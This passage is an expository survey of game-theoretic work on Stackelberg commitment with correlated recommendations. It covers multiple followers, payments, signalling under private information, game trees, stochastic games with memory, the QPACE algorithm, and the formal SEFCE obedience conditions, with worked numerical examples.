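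The one-recommendation proof fails with two followers because their obedience conditions overlap. Shifting all the probability onto the outcome with the manager at A and the lion at B leaves the lion content, but the photographer now knows where the lion is and goes to B. The plan works because the lion learns where the manager will be and the photographer does not, which is impossible under an ordinary commitment because both followers receive the same information.

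The merged program extends to any number of followers by adding obedience conditions for each of them. A computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, although the table grows quickly with the number of players. Ordinary mixed commitments are much harder to optimise with several followers, because the followers then play a game among themselves. If they play the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, finding that equilibrium is NP-hard, even approximately. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, but the theorem about correlated equilibrium still holds if the leader can send recommendations. She does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, because her program is the one for correlated equilibrium without her own obedience conditions.

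How often the leader needs correlated advice depends on the type of game and the number of followers. Conitzer and Korzhyk computed optimal plans for 50 games of each type, with ten moves per player, and counted the plans in which a follower's recommendation gave no information about anyone else's move. In games with random payoffs, this was true of all the plans with one follower, 16% of those with two and 2% of those with three. In some structured games, such as a majority vote, it was true of every plan, regardless of the number of followers.

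### Several leaders

If a group of players can commit jointly, the same program applies with the obedience conditions of all its members removed. This assumes that nobody leaves the group. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, the leaders first take turns to opt in or out of the commitment. Anyone who opts out becomes a follower, and the remaining leaders decide again. A correlation device, acting as the mediator, has a published lottery for every possible sequence of departures. Once nobody else wants to leave, it draws recommendations from the lottery for the sequence that occurred. The remaining leaders must follow their recommendations, while followers do so only if they can't do better by deviating.

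An agreement is stable if no leader gains by being the first to leave. Stable agreements always exist, because the device can use the same correlated equilibrium after every sequence of departures, so that leaving changes nothing. But a stable agreement may rest on an empty threat, because the lottery that punishes a departing leader may be so bad for the other leaders that they would leave too. Castiglioni and colleagues therefore define perfect stability, which requires that no leader wants to leave after any sequence of departures. Perfectly stable agreements also always exist.

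An agreement may not exist if the remaining leaders must also always choose a lottery that they can't all improve on. In a counterexample with three leaders, players 1 and 2 can each get 2 by leaving first, because of what the remaining two leaders would then choose. No lottery gives both of them 2, so the three can't stay together. With only one leader these complications disappear, and every version of the concept reduces to Conitzer and Korzhyk's plan.

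### Payments

A leader who can promise money has another way to make a follower obey. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, give a game in which she needs both payments and randomisation:

| | Left | Right | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Top** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −2 |

The leader can make a profit only at Bottom-Left. Without payments, the follower prefers Right to Left unless she always plays Top, which loses her 1. If she always plays Bottom and relies on payments alone, she has to pay him 2 to choose Left over Middle, which leaves her with nothing. If she instead plays Top with probability 1/3 and promises to pay him 1 at Bottom-Left, each of his moves is worth 2/3 to him. He breaks the tie in her favour by choosing Left, and she gets 2/3 · (2 − 1) − 1/3 = 1/3.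 The risk of Top makes Middle less attractive to him, and the payment makes Left as good as Right.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld then add recommendations. The leader promises each follower a payment for following each recommendation, and the obedience condition adds this payment to the follower's payoff from obeying. One linear program still finds the best plan for any number of followers. Without recommendations, the problem is NP-hard with two followers, even if the leader has only one move and so nothing to randomise. With a single follower, the shifting argument still holds because the expected payments scale with the probabilities, so the leader has no reason to use a second recommendation even when payments are allowed.

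### Private information

Recommendations are useful even with a single follower if he knows something the leader does not. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, extended commitment with signals to games where either player has private information. *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, by Li and Zhu (2022), adapts an example from that line of work. A start-up plans to sell either product 1, with probability 0.55, or product 2, with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. A large firm, the leader, secretly decides which product to compete in. The firm gets 1 if the start-up stays out of the market and 0 if it enters. A start-up with product 1 stays out if the chance of competition in that product is at least 2/3, and one with product 2 stays out if the chance is at least 1/2. No randomised plan deters both, so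 the firm deters the start-up with product 1, which is more likely, and gets 0.55 on average.

The firm can also compete in each product half the time and send signals that depend on the start-up's type. A start-up with product 2 gets no useful information and stays out. A start-up with product 1 hears "stay out" whenever the firm is competing in product 1 and half the time when it isn't. It therefore hears the warning on three quarters of draws, and the warning is true two thirds of the time, which is just enough to keep it out. The firm gets 0.45 + 0.55 · 0.75 = 0.8625. Sending both types the same signal would add nothing, by the same averaging argument as before. The firm gains by splitting one mixture differently for each type, as the manager did with the lion and the photographer.

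The firm has to ask the start-up for its type, but a start-up with product 2 would claim to have product 1, because it would then learn something about the firm's choice from the signals. It would enter on three quarters of draws, and the firm's payoff would fall to 0.525, less than it gets without signals. Li and Zhu show that a leader who allows for such lies can still gain from signalling in some games and can never lose from it, because she can send signals that reveal nothing. She may be able to approach her best payoff but not reach it.

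Recommendations also help when the leader has information about something she doesn't control. Suppose 40% of a seller's goods are sound, and a customer gains 1 from a sound item and loses 1 from a defective one. Without advice the customer never buys. If the seller can commit to recommending every sound item and two thirds of the defective ones, half of the recommended items are sound, so the customer follows the advice and buys 80% of the time. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. The one-recommendation proof doesn't apply here because it would require the seller to recommend every item, and the customer would follow that advice only if at least half of all the goods were sound.

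Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, shows that such a seller does not need to commit to the advice. Suppose the seller earns 1 per sale and commits to a lottery that, with probability 1/3, imposes a large fine, payable to a third party, for selling a defective item. The seller sees the result, but the customer does not. The seller then recommends exactly the right share of defective items out of self-interest and never pays the fine. Geffner proves that, in general, a private lottery over payment schemes with fines of this kind earns the adviser exactly as much as Bayesian persuasion does, and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best lottery. If the adviser must fix a single payment scheme in advance, finding the best one is NP-hard even when the other player has only two possible actions.

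## 2010 to 2013: why recommendations matter once the follower moves more than once

A leader gains nothing from recommendations when facing one uninformed follower who moves only once. The proof covers only a single decision, so it leaves open what happens when the follower's early choice depends on what he expects later. The first work on commitment in game trees left out recommendations and examined how hard it is to find the best ordinary mixed commitment.

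### Ordinary commitment in game trees

Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer published the main results in 2010, and Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013) gives them in full. The problem is easy for a tree with one follower, perfect information and no chance moves. A computer works up from the leaves and stores the payoff pairs that the leader can bring about from each position. At her own positions she can mix two branches, which adds every pair on the line segment between a pair from one branch and a pair from the other. At the follower's positions she can steer him into a branch only if it pays him at least the punishment value of every other branch, so the computer discards the pairs that pay him less. At the root, the leader picks the remaining pair that is best for her.

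In the background section's example, the left branch contributes the line between (4, 0) and (0, 2). The computer removes the part that gives the follower less than his punishment value of 1, and the best remaining pair for the leader is (2, 1). For a tree with n decision positions and m leaves, the running time grows no faster than n · m².

Most extensions of the game make the problem NP-hard. The table assumes that the leader can commit at every position at no cost.

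| Game | Pure commitment | Mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one follower | Easy | Easy |
| Tree, several followers | Easy | NP-hard |
| Shared positions, one follower | Easy | NP-hard |
| Shared positions, several followers | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Hidden moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Shared positions" means that different courses of play can lead to the same position, which appears only once in the description of the game. The difficulty arises because the leader must use the same probabilities at that position however play reached it, so a promise that attracts the follower along one path may undermine a threat along another. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the same kind of game when strategies can depend on a modest amount of memory, and extends it to games where play can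 return to an earlier position.

Hidden moves cause a similar problem, because the leader must act in the same way throughout an information set. With chance moves, the follower decides whether to enter a branch based on his average payoff over the chance outcomes that could follow. The leader can lower that average only so far before the follower refuses to enter, so the leader must choose the outcomes after which the follower gets less. This choice resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items under a weight limit.

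The result for several followers is more surprising, since the tree contains neither hidden moves nor chance. Letchford and Conitzer showed that a leader's best commitment can itself imitate a chance move. Suppose that the leader and one follower take turns, and each can stop the game or continue:

1. The follower can stop and get 2/3, which leaves the leader with 0.
2. The leader can stop, which pays her 1/3 and him 1.
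3. The follower can stop and get 1/2, which again leaves her with 0.
4. The leader can stop, which pays her 2/9 and him 1, or continue to the end, which pays her 1 and him 0.

The leader would like to reach the end, but the first follower will stop at step 3 unless she stops at step 4 with probability at least 1/2. If that probability is exactly 1/2, continuing past step 3 is worth 1/2 to him. To keep him from stopping at step 1, she must raise the value of continuing to 2/3, and the best way for her to do so is to stop at step 2 with probability 1/3. The game then finishes at step 2, at step 4 or at the end with probability 1/3 each. Adding further choices for a second follower below these three outcomes can recreate the hard problems that chance moves create. This construction works only if the leader can randomise. With pure commitments, the problem stays easy on a tree for any number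 of followers.

Even the easy cases are easy to solve only relative to the size of the game tree. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) points out that when two players repeat the same game, the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and so does the running time of any method that needs the whole tree.

Recommendations ease the difficulty with chance moves only when the follower receives them during play. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024) note in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* that the 2010 hardness result also covers leaders who recommend a complete strategy before play starts.

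### A follower who can leave

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, give a small game in which such advice is worth a great deal. The follower first decides whether to leave or go on. If he leaves, he gets 1 and the leader gets 0. If he goes on, both players move at the same time in this table, where the leader picks the row:

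| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

The original uses a small number ε instead of 0.1. The leader gets a positive payoff only at U-L. The follower goes on only if he expects at least 1, but U-L gives him just 0.1.

Suppose first that she makes an ordinary mixed commitment and plays U with probability p. In the table, he expects 0.1p from L and 2(1 − p) from R. He chooses L only if p is at least 20/21, or about 95%. But then going on is worth at most 0.1 to him, so he leaves. If p is lower, he either leaves or goes on and plays R, which always gives her 0. Every ordinary commitment therefore gives her 0.

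Under a recommendation plan, the leader draws U for herself and L for the follower with probability q, and D and R with probability 1 − q. She always recommends that he go on, and recommends L or R only after he does.

- If he hears L, he knows that she is playing U. Obeying pays him 0.1 and switching to R pays him 0.
- If he hears R, he knows that she is playing D. Obeying pays him 2 and switching to L pays him 0.
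- At his first decision he has heard neither. Going on is worth 0.1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 1.9q, and leaving is worth 1. He goes on if q is at most 1/1.9, which is 10/19.

At q = 10/19 the follower is indifferent between leaving and going on, and he breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so she gets 2 · 10/19, or about 1.05. No other plan does better, because she earns 2 only at U-L, and adding other pairs of moves or sometimes recommending that he leave would take probability away from U-L. Letchford and colleagues chose slightly different odds so that the follower would strictly prefer to go on. With ε = 0.1, their plan uses U-L 40% of the time and gives her 0.8 and him 1.24.

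The advice must come after the follower's first decision. If he heard L before it, he would leave, because leaving gives him 1 and continuing would give him 0.1. If he heard R, he would continue and collect 2. The leader would get nothing in either case.

### Where the one-recommendation proof breaks

In the one-shot proof, the leader drops the recommendation that pays her less and scales up the other. Here L pays her 2 on average and R pays her 0, so she would drop R. Scaling does preserve the obedience condition for L, since 0.1 is still more than 0. But there is now a further condition, for the follower's first decision:

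0.1 · q + 2 · (1 − q) ≥ 1.

This condition compares the sum of what he gets after the two recommendations with a fixed number. At q = 10/19, L contributes 1/19 and R contributes 18/19, for a sum of exactly 1. If she drops R and always recommends L, the sum falls to 0.1 and he leaves. If she drops L instead, he continues and gets 2, and she gets nothing.

The plan is still a lottery over two ordinary commitments for the second stage. Always playing U gives her a high payoff, but he would not go on to that stage if he knew it was coming. He would go on if she committed to always playing D, but then she gets nothing. In a one-shot game she could use the better of the two. Here she has to include D in the lottery to keep him in the game, because he decides whether to go on by looking at the average.

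An ordinary mixture of U and D doesn't give the leader the same result, even with the same probabilities. Unless the follower knows which row she has drawn, he plays R against almost any mixture, and she gets nothing even when she has drawn U. The recommendation lets him match her row each time. Because it arrives after his chance to leave has passed, he can't leave when she has drawn the row he dislikes.

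### Advice about a move still to come

In this first game the leader could have achieved the same result by waiting until the follower had gone on and then showing him her row. In a second game by the same researchers, showing her move when she makes it is too late. It has three steps:

1. The follower leaves, which pays (0, 2), or goes on.
2. The follower stops, which pays (2, 1), or continues.
3. The leader ends the game with U, which pays (0, 3), or D, which pays (ε, 0), where ε is a very small positive number.

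The leader wants the follower to go on and then stop. He won't, because that would give him 1 instead of 2. She can reward him only by promising U, but he gets that reward by continuing rather than stopping.

The leader's best plan is to toss a fair coin between U and D before play. She recommends that the follower go on at his first decision. At his second, she recommends continuing if she has drawn U and stopping if she has drawn D. He obeys the advice to continue because it gives him 3 instead of 1, and the advice to stop because continuing would lead to D and give him 0. At his first decision, going on is therefore worth half of 3 plus half of 1, which is 2, the same as leaving. He goes on, and she gets 2 half the time, for an average of 1. She can't recommend stopping more often, because going on would then be worth less than 2 to him.

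The same fair coin is useless to her if he learns the result at any other time:

| When he learns the draw | What he does | Leader, follower |
|---|---|---|
| Before his first decision | Goes all the way if it is U, leaves if it is D | 0, 2.5 |
| Between his two decisions | Goes on, then continues if it is U and stops if it is D | 1, 2 |
| After his second decision | Leaves | 0, 2 |

In the last case he reasons backwards. If he reached the second decision without news, continuing would be worth 1.5, more than stopping. But 1.5 is less than the 2 he gets by leaving at once.

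Changing the odds barely helps the leader. If the follower gets no news at his second decision, he stops there only if the chance of U is at most 1/3. Going on is then worth just 1 to him, so he leaves instead. He also leaves if the chance of U is between 1/3 and 2/3. If it is at least 2/3, he goes on and continues to the end, and the leader gets ε only when she plays D, which gives her at most ε/3 on average.

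In the version with ε, the plan needs commitment as well as recommendations. This version comes from *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, in which Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues briefly summarise the work. A leader who reached the last step without a commitment would always choose D. The follower would foresee this and choose to leave at the start rather than continue. Recommendations alone were enough in Letchford and colleagues' original version, where both final moves paid the leader 0 against R. She would have been willing to play whichever move the plan called for, even if nothing bound her to it.

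### How large the gaps can be

Letchford and colleagues also compared what a player can get from commitment alone with what it can get from correlation alone. They proved that either can be worth arbitrarily many times as much as the other. Correlation here means that the players receive recommendations during play from a correlated equilibrium, in which the leader must also be willing to obey.

The first proof uses a one-shot game, shown here with ε = 0.01:

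| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0.01, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0.99, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader prefers U whatever the follower does. He replies with L and she gets 0.01, and since U-L is the only correlated equilibrium, no mediator can help her. If she commits to D, he plays R and she gets 0.99. Committing to play U and D with equal probability gives her slightly more, 0.995. As ε shrinks, her payoff goes to 0 without commitment and to 1 with it, so the ratio of the second to the first grows without limit. Adding recommendations to the commitment gains her nothing, because the game has one follower who moves once.

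The second proof needs two stages. In the first, the players face this table:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | Second stage | 0, 0.5 |
| **D** | 0.02, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The second stage is a coordination problem:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.01 |
| **D** | 0.01, 1 | 0, 0 |

The leader gets 1 at U-R in the second stage and at most 0.02 from any other outcome. An ordinary commitment can't get her more than 0.02. If she plays U in the second stage often enough for the follower to reply with R, that stage is worth at most 0.01 to him, so he avoids it by choosing R in the first stage. To get him to enter the second stage, she must play D there at least half the time, but then he replies with L and she gets at most 0.01.

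Now suppose that neither player can commit, but a mediator tosses a fair coin when they reach the second stage and recommends U-R or D-L. Both players obey, because each would get 0 by switching alone. Each then expects 0.505 from the second stage. In the first stage, the leader prefers U, since D would give her 0.02, and the follower prefers L, since R would give him 0.5. The leader gets about 25 times as much as she would from her best ordinary commitment, and the factor grows without limit as ε shrinks.

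The mediator can raise the leader's payoff to 0.51 by recommending U-R slightly more often, until the follower is indifferent about entering the second stage. Letting her commit as well would not raise it further, because the players' second-stage payoffs never total more than 1.01 and the follower needs at least 0.5 to enter. The example therefore also shows that recommendations can multiply a leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor even when she can already commit.

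The ratios are so large partly because the smaller payoff is close to zero. In absolute terms, the leader gains just under 1 in the first example and about 0.5 in the second, out of a maximum possible payoff of 1. These are still large gains, but the theorems concern games built to produce them and do not show how common such games are.

### Stochastic games and memory

Letchford and colleagues proved these results in a study of stochastic games. In a stochastic game, play passes between states, and in each state the players choose moves from a table. Their moves determine their payoffs for that round and the probability of each next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less, so a payoff two rounds from now is multiplied by γ². The four games above are small stochastic games with γ = 1. The two theorems also hold for smaller positive values of γ, because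 the second-stage payoffs can be enlarged to cancel the discount.

Play can reach the same state by many routes and may return to it many times. If the leader can remember what has happened before, how she plays there may depend on it. A strategy that depends only on the current state is called stationary.

Vorobeychik and Singh's *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, also from 2012, stated that stationary strategies suffice for the leader, while Letchford and colleagues wrote that they are generally not optimal. A simple example supports Letchford and colleagues. The follower either helps the leader, which gives her 1 and him 0, or refuses, which gives her 0 and him 1. Both choices lead to the same second state, where she can give him 2 or nothing without lowering her own payoff. If she remembers what he did, she can commit to rewarding him only if he helped.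 With little or no discounting, he helps and she gets 1. Under a stationary strategy, she treats him the same whether or not he helped, so he refuses and she gets 0.

Memory also affects how hard the best commitment is to compute. Letchford and colleagues considered leaders with no memory, leaders who remember a fixed number of rounds, and leaders who remember everything, each with and without recommendations:

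| | No memory | A fixed number of rounds | Full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With recommendations** | NP-hard | NP-hard | Can be approximated in polynomial time |
| **Without recommendations** | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The proofs for limited memory use the same kind of list of logical requirements as von Stengel and Forges's hardness proof. Chance again picks one requirement, but now the leader tries to earn 1 by satisfying part of it. Each variable has its own state, where she gives the follower either 1 or nothing. The variable is "true" if she commits to giving him 1 for certain, and "false" if she commits to never doing so.

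If the leader relies on "x is true", the follower has to give up a sure payoff of 1 and move to the state for x, which pays the leader 1. He agrees only if she is certain to pay him there. If she relies on "y is false", he chooses between ending the game, which pays her 1 and him nothing, and moving to the state for y in the hope of being paid. He ends the game only if she has committed never to pay there. She can earn 1 every time only if a single assignment satisfies the whole list, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

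The assignment has to be consistent because a leader without memory must behave the same way in the state for x, whichever requirement led there. If she remembered the route, she could treat x as true after one requirement and false after another. The assignment must also be consistent for a leader who remembers a fixed number of rounds if the game has that many idle rounds before each variable's state, because she has forgotten the route by the time she arrives.

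Full memory removes this obstacle, but ordinary commitment is still hard to compute because stochastic games can include chance moves, which already made the problem hard in game trees. For the only remaining case, full memory with recommendations, Letchford and colleagues gave a method for getting close to the optimum, but they did not settle whether a computer could find the exact optimum quickly.

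### Approximating the best plan

Their method adapts QPACE, an algorithm for correlated equilibria in stochastic games that MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues had published in 2011 in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. For each state, QPACE keeps an "achievable set" containing every combination of payoffs the players could get from that state onwards in some equilibrium. It starts with sets that are certainly too large and shrinks them round by round until they almost stop changing.

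In each round, the algorithm first works out which future payoffs could follow each pair of moves, by averaging the sets of the possible next states. It then imposes the obedience conditions. Let p(a, c) be the probability that the leader plays a and recommends c in the current state, and let v(a, c) be the follower's immediate payoff. Write w(a, c) for the future payoff that the plan promises him if he obeys, and m(a, d) for his punishment value in the future if he plays d instead. For every recommendation c and every alternative d, the condition is

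Σ p(a, c) · [v(a, c) + γ · w(a, c)] ≥ Σ p(a, c) · [v(a, d) + γ · m(a, d)],

where the sums run over the leader's moves a. Without the terms that contain γ, this would be the obedience condition for a one-shot game. The additional terms allow the plan to reward obedience later and to punish disobedience for the rest of the game. The promised payoffs w are unknowns, so multiplying them by the probabilities would make the problem non-linear. QPACE avoids this by treating each product p(a, c) · w(a, c) as a single variable, so linear programming still works.

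The exact achievable sets can keep gaining corners as the rounds go by, so QPACE encloses each set in a shape whose sides face fixed directions and stores only how far out each side lies. MacDermed and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken from earlier. With eight directions, eight numbers describe the set. For example, each player's payoff in a correlated equilibrium lies between 2 and 7, and the average of the two payoffs lies between 3.6 and 5.25. To update a side, the algorithm solves one linear program to find the furthest point in that direction that satisfies the obedience conditions.

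The original algorithm imposes obedience conditions on every player. To find the best recommendation plan, Letchford and colleagues deleted the leader's conditions, as Conitzer and Korzhyk had done for one-shot games. The leader's commitment also makes the punishments believable, even though they last for the rest of the game.

The first game in this section shows what the sets contain. Once the follower has gone on, the leader can bring about every payoff pair on the line from (2, 0.1) to (0, 2) by changing the odds of her two recommendations. The condition at his first decision keeps only the pairs that give him at least 1, and the best of these for her is (1.05, 1).

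For any chosen margin of error, the modified algorithm runs in polynomial time. Its answer includes every exact solution, plus some plans that the follower could gain by disobeying, but never by more than the margin. In Letchford and colleagues' tests, the running time grew in proportion to the number of states, the number of pairs of moves, and one divided by the margin. An extra decimal place of accuracy therefore takes about ten times as long.

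Deleting the leader's conditions hardly changed QPACE's running time. QPACE starts each linear program from the solution to the previous round's version, which is usually close to the new solution, so deleting the conditions saved little work. MacDermed and colleagues had found QPACE about 240 times faster than its predecessor on random games with ten states and two moves per player.

### How much commitment adds in random games

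With a working algorithm, Letchford and colleagues could measure the value of commitment in randomly generated games. They usually gave each game five states and two moves per player, and they averaged the results over 1,000 games at a time. For each game they compared the leader's payoff from the best recommendation plan with her payoffs from two correlated equilibria, the one that suited her best and one that the players might reach by bargaining. They chose the bargaining equilibrium with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a standard rule that favours equal gains.

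Letting the leader choose her favourite equilibrium instead of bargaining over it raised her payoff much more than adding the power to commit afterwards, especially when the players cared a lot about the future. With such a high discount factor, players in a correlated equilibrium can already threaten each other with long punishments, which achieve much of what commitment would. The gain from commitment also shrank slightly as the number of moves grew, because a larger game is more likely to have a correlated equilibrium close to the leader's best possible outcome.

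The follower did worse as γ, the weight on future payoffs, increased. When γ is low, there are few equilibria to choose from, and both players tend to get similar payoffs in them. A high γ gives a selfish leader more ways to force the follower along a path that suits her.

Random payoffs may not resemble those in any real conflict, and these averages are compatible with the extreme gaps in the theorems. The experiments measure how much commitment adds to recommendations. They leave out ordinary mixed commitment, which is NP-hard to optimise in stochastic games even for a leader with full memory, so they don't show how much recommendations would add to it.

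## 2015: the formal definition and the conditions for obedience

Letchford and colleagues worked with recommendation plans in 2012 but did not define them formally. Bošanský and colleagues formally defined them in 2015 and called the best plan for the leader a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium (SEFCE). They modelled it on the EFCE, in which players open a sealed recommendation each time they reach a decision. In a SEFCE, the leader runs the lottery for her own benefit and has committed to her part of it, so only the follower needs an incentive to follow the recommendations.

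### The definition

Before play, the leader draws a pair (x, y), where x is a pure strategy for herself and y is one for the follower. Let φ(x, y) be the probability of that pair and u(x, y) her expected payoff if both players follow it. A SEFCE is a lottery φ that maximises

Σ φ(x, y) · u(x, y)

among all the lotteries that the follower is willing to obey. He is willing to obey if, at every position s where he may have to move, for every recommendation a that he may hear there and every other way d of playing from s onwards,

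Σ φ(x, y) · v(x, y) ≥ Σ φ(x, y) · v(x, d).

Here v is his expected payoff from s onwards, and both sums run over the pairs that lead to s and recommend a there. Because d also covers his later moves, he can't gain by disobeying once and then choosing his own moves for the rest of the game.

The follower knows φ from the start. At s he also knows every move so far and every recommendation he has received, including the current one. He can discard the pairs that don't fit this history and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. These give him the probability of each future move and recommendation. In 2016, *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues) restated the definition for games with hidden moves, where the follower may not know which position in an information set he has reached.

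### An example

Bošanský and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game that adds an earlier decision to an example from the background section:

1. The follower leaves, which pays him 2, or goes on.
2. He goes left or right.
3. The leader ends the game. On the left she chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 2), and on the right between (0, 1) and (1, 3), with her payoff first.

Suppose that she gets 0 if he leaves. (Her best commitments would be the same for any payoff up to 1.)

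Without the first decision, the leader's best commitment pays her 2, as the background section showed. It pays the follower only 1, so here he would leave. To bring him to the left with an ordinary commitment, she has to give him 2 there, which means always choosing (0, 2) and getting nothing. On the right she can get at most 1. Her best ordinary commitment is therefore to choose (1, 3) on the right, which pays her 1 and him 3. She would get the same without commitment, since she would choose (1, 3) anyway once he had gone right.

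With recommendations she can get 1.5. She always advises him to go on, and if he does, she advises left or right according to a fair coin:

- **If she recommends left,** she will toss another fair coin between (4, 0) and (0, 2) on the left, which is worth (2, 1) on average. If he goes right instead, she will choose (0, 1). He gets 1 either way, and he breaks the tie in her favour by obeying.
- **If she recommends right,** she will choose (1, 3) there. If he goes left instead, she will choose (4, 0). He gets 3 by obeying and 0 by disobeying.

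At his first decision, the follower doesn't know which recommendation will come next. His expected payoff from going on is 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3), the same as from leaving. He goes on, and the leader's expected payoff is 1.5 (half of 2 plus half of 1).

No plan that he would obey gives her an average payoff above 1.5. He can get at least 1 by going right, so he will go left only if he expects at least 1 there. Her payoff plus half of his is at most 2.5 on the left if he gets at least 1 there, at most 2.5 on the right, and 1 if he leaves, so the average of this sum over all draws is at most 2.5. He must average at least 2, since he could always leave, so half of his average is at least 1 and hers is at most 1.5.

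Written as a lottery over complete plans, her commitment has three possible draws:

| Probability | Recommendations | Leader's choice on the left | Leader's choice on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Go on, then left | (4, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1/4 | Go on, then left | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 1/2 | Go on, then right | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |

Čermák and colleagues give the same probabilities for a variant in which leaving leads to further moves and the leader must also commit to a threat against leaving.

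### What the follower learns from a recommendation

When players take turns, the follower already knows every past move and the odds of every chance move. A recommendation can therefore only tell him something about what the leader will do later. In the example, his beliefs at the second decision change as follows:

| | Chance of (4, 0) on the left | Chance of (1, 3) on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation | 3/4 | 1/2 |
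| After hearing "left" | 1/2 | 0 |
| After hearing "right" | 1 | 1 |

Instead of recommending left, the leader could give him the same information by announcing that she will toss a coin on the left and choose (0, 1) on the right. He would then go left for the same reason as before. In this sense, advice to a single follower partly discloses the leader's own plans at the point when he has to choose.

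The leader also has to commit to the odds of the disclosure. Once the follower has gone on, recommending left gives her a payoff of 2 and recommending right gives her 1, so without this commitment she would always recommend left. The follower would foresee this, expect 1 from going on, and leave.

On the right, the leader needs to choose (1, 3) as a reward if the follower went there on her advice, and threaten to choose (0, 1) if he goes there against it. An ordinary commitment can't do both because it gives her only one set of odds at that position.

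### The obedience condition when every move is visible

The general condition compares obedience with every possible way of playing the rest of the game, and their number can be enormous. If players take turns and see every move, a much shorter condition is enough. Write sa for the position that follows move a at position s. Let w(sa) be the follower's expected payoff from there if both players keep to the plan, and let m(sb) be his punishment value after a different move b. The leader can make him obey exactly when, for every recommendation a that he may hear at s and every other move b,

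w(sa) ≥ m(sb).

She can't promise him less because he could play b instead. Whatever she has planned after b, his beliefs about it amount to some mixed strategy. By the definition of the punishment value, his best reply to any mixed strategy gives him at least m(sb), so he would disobey if w(sa) were smaller than m(sb).

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose that it holds at every decision the plan can reach, and that the leader responds to any disobedience by holding the follower to his punishment value for the rest of the game. From the first time he disobeys, he earns at most m(sb), which is no more than he would have got by obeying. He therefore can't gain by disobeying, whether at once or later.

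In the example, the punishment values are still 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the whole obedience check comes down to three comparisons:

| Recommendation | Payoff from obeying | Punishment value after the other move |
|---|---|---|
| Go on | 2 | 2 |
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 3 | 0 |

Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022), in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, call the largest punishment value among the other moves the "minimum required incentive", since it is the least that the leader has to promise. Meeting it can substantially reduce her payoff. In one of their examples, the follower leaves or stays, and if he stays the leader chooses between (10, −1) and (−1, 1). If leaving gives him k, between −1 and 1, and is bad enough for her that she wants him to stay, she has to mix the two outcomes so that staying also gives him k on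 average. Her expected payoff is then (9 − 11k)/2, which is 4.5 if k is 0 and 1.75 if k is 0.5. Each unit increase in k lowers it by 5.5.

Zhang and colleagues' version has a single threshold for each position, which is the follower's best punishment value over all his moves, including the recommended one. Including that move does not change which plans pass. If he is willing to obey from sa onwards, the plan must already give him at least m(sa) there, since otherwise he could do better by disobeying later. Because the threshold covers every move, it is the same whichever one the leader recommends, and a computer can calculate it without any information about the plan.

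A single threshold no longer works if both players move at once, because the follower may then learn something about the leader's simultaneous move from his recommendation. In the previous section's first game, he learned from hearing L that she was playing U. Bošanský and colleagues' condition for concurrent-move games is the one from the adapted QPACE algorithm, without the immediate payoffs and the discount factor. The follower averages the punishment values using what he has learned from the recommendation, so his best way to disobey may depend on the recommendation. The leader still needs to consider only one act of disobedience at a time, because punishment follows immediately.

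All of these conditions assume that the leader can tell when the follower has disobeyed. If the follower's moves are hidden, the leader may not know when to start punishing him, which makes the problem considerably harder.

### Why the harshest punishment is free

If the follower obeys, the leader does not carry out her threat, so it does not matter how much doing so would hurt her. She can therefore choose her threats solely by how much they would hurt him.

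Zhang and colleagues prove this for all games in which the players take turns. Given any plan that the follower obeys, they replace whatever the leader would have done after disobedience with the harshest punishment available. This makes disobedience no more attractive than before, so the follower still obeys. Play after obedience is unchanged, so both players' expected payoffs stay the same. Restricting the search to plans with maximum punishment therefore never lowers the best payoff the leader can achieve.

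After the follower disobeys, the players in effect face a zero-sum game, because the leader cares only about lowering his payoff. If they take turns, a computer can solve this game from the leaves upwards, and the leader doesn't need to randomise to punish him. In a concurrent-move game she may have to randomise, as she did in the two-by-two game.

Weaker threats would lower the leader's payoff a lot in the example. If, after recommending left, she could hold the follower's payoff on the right only to 1.25 instead of 1, she would have to promise him 1.25 on the left, which would lower her own payoff there from 2 to 1.5. He would then accept a slightly higher chance of being sent left, 4/7 instead of 1/2, but her average payoff would still fall to about 1.29. If she could hold him only to 1.5, her payoff on the left would be 1, the same as on the right, and recommendations would not help her.

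The argument assumes that the follower never disobeys by mistake and believes that the leader would punish him for disobeying. If either assumption fails, a harsh threat can do harm.

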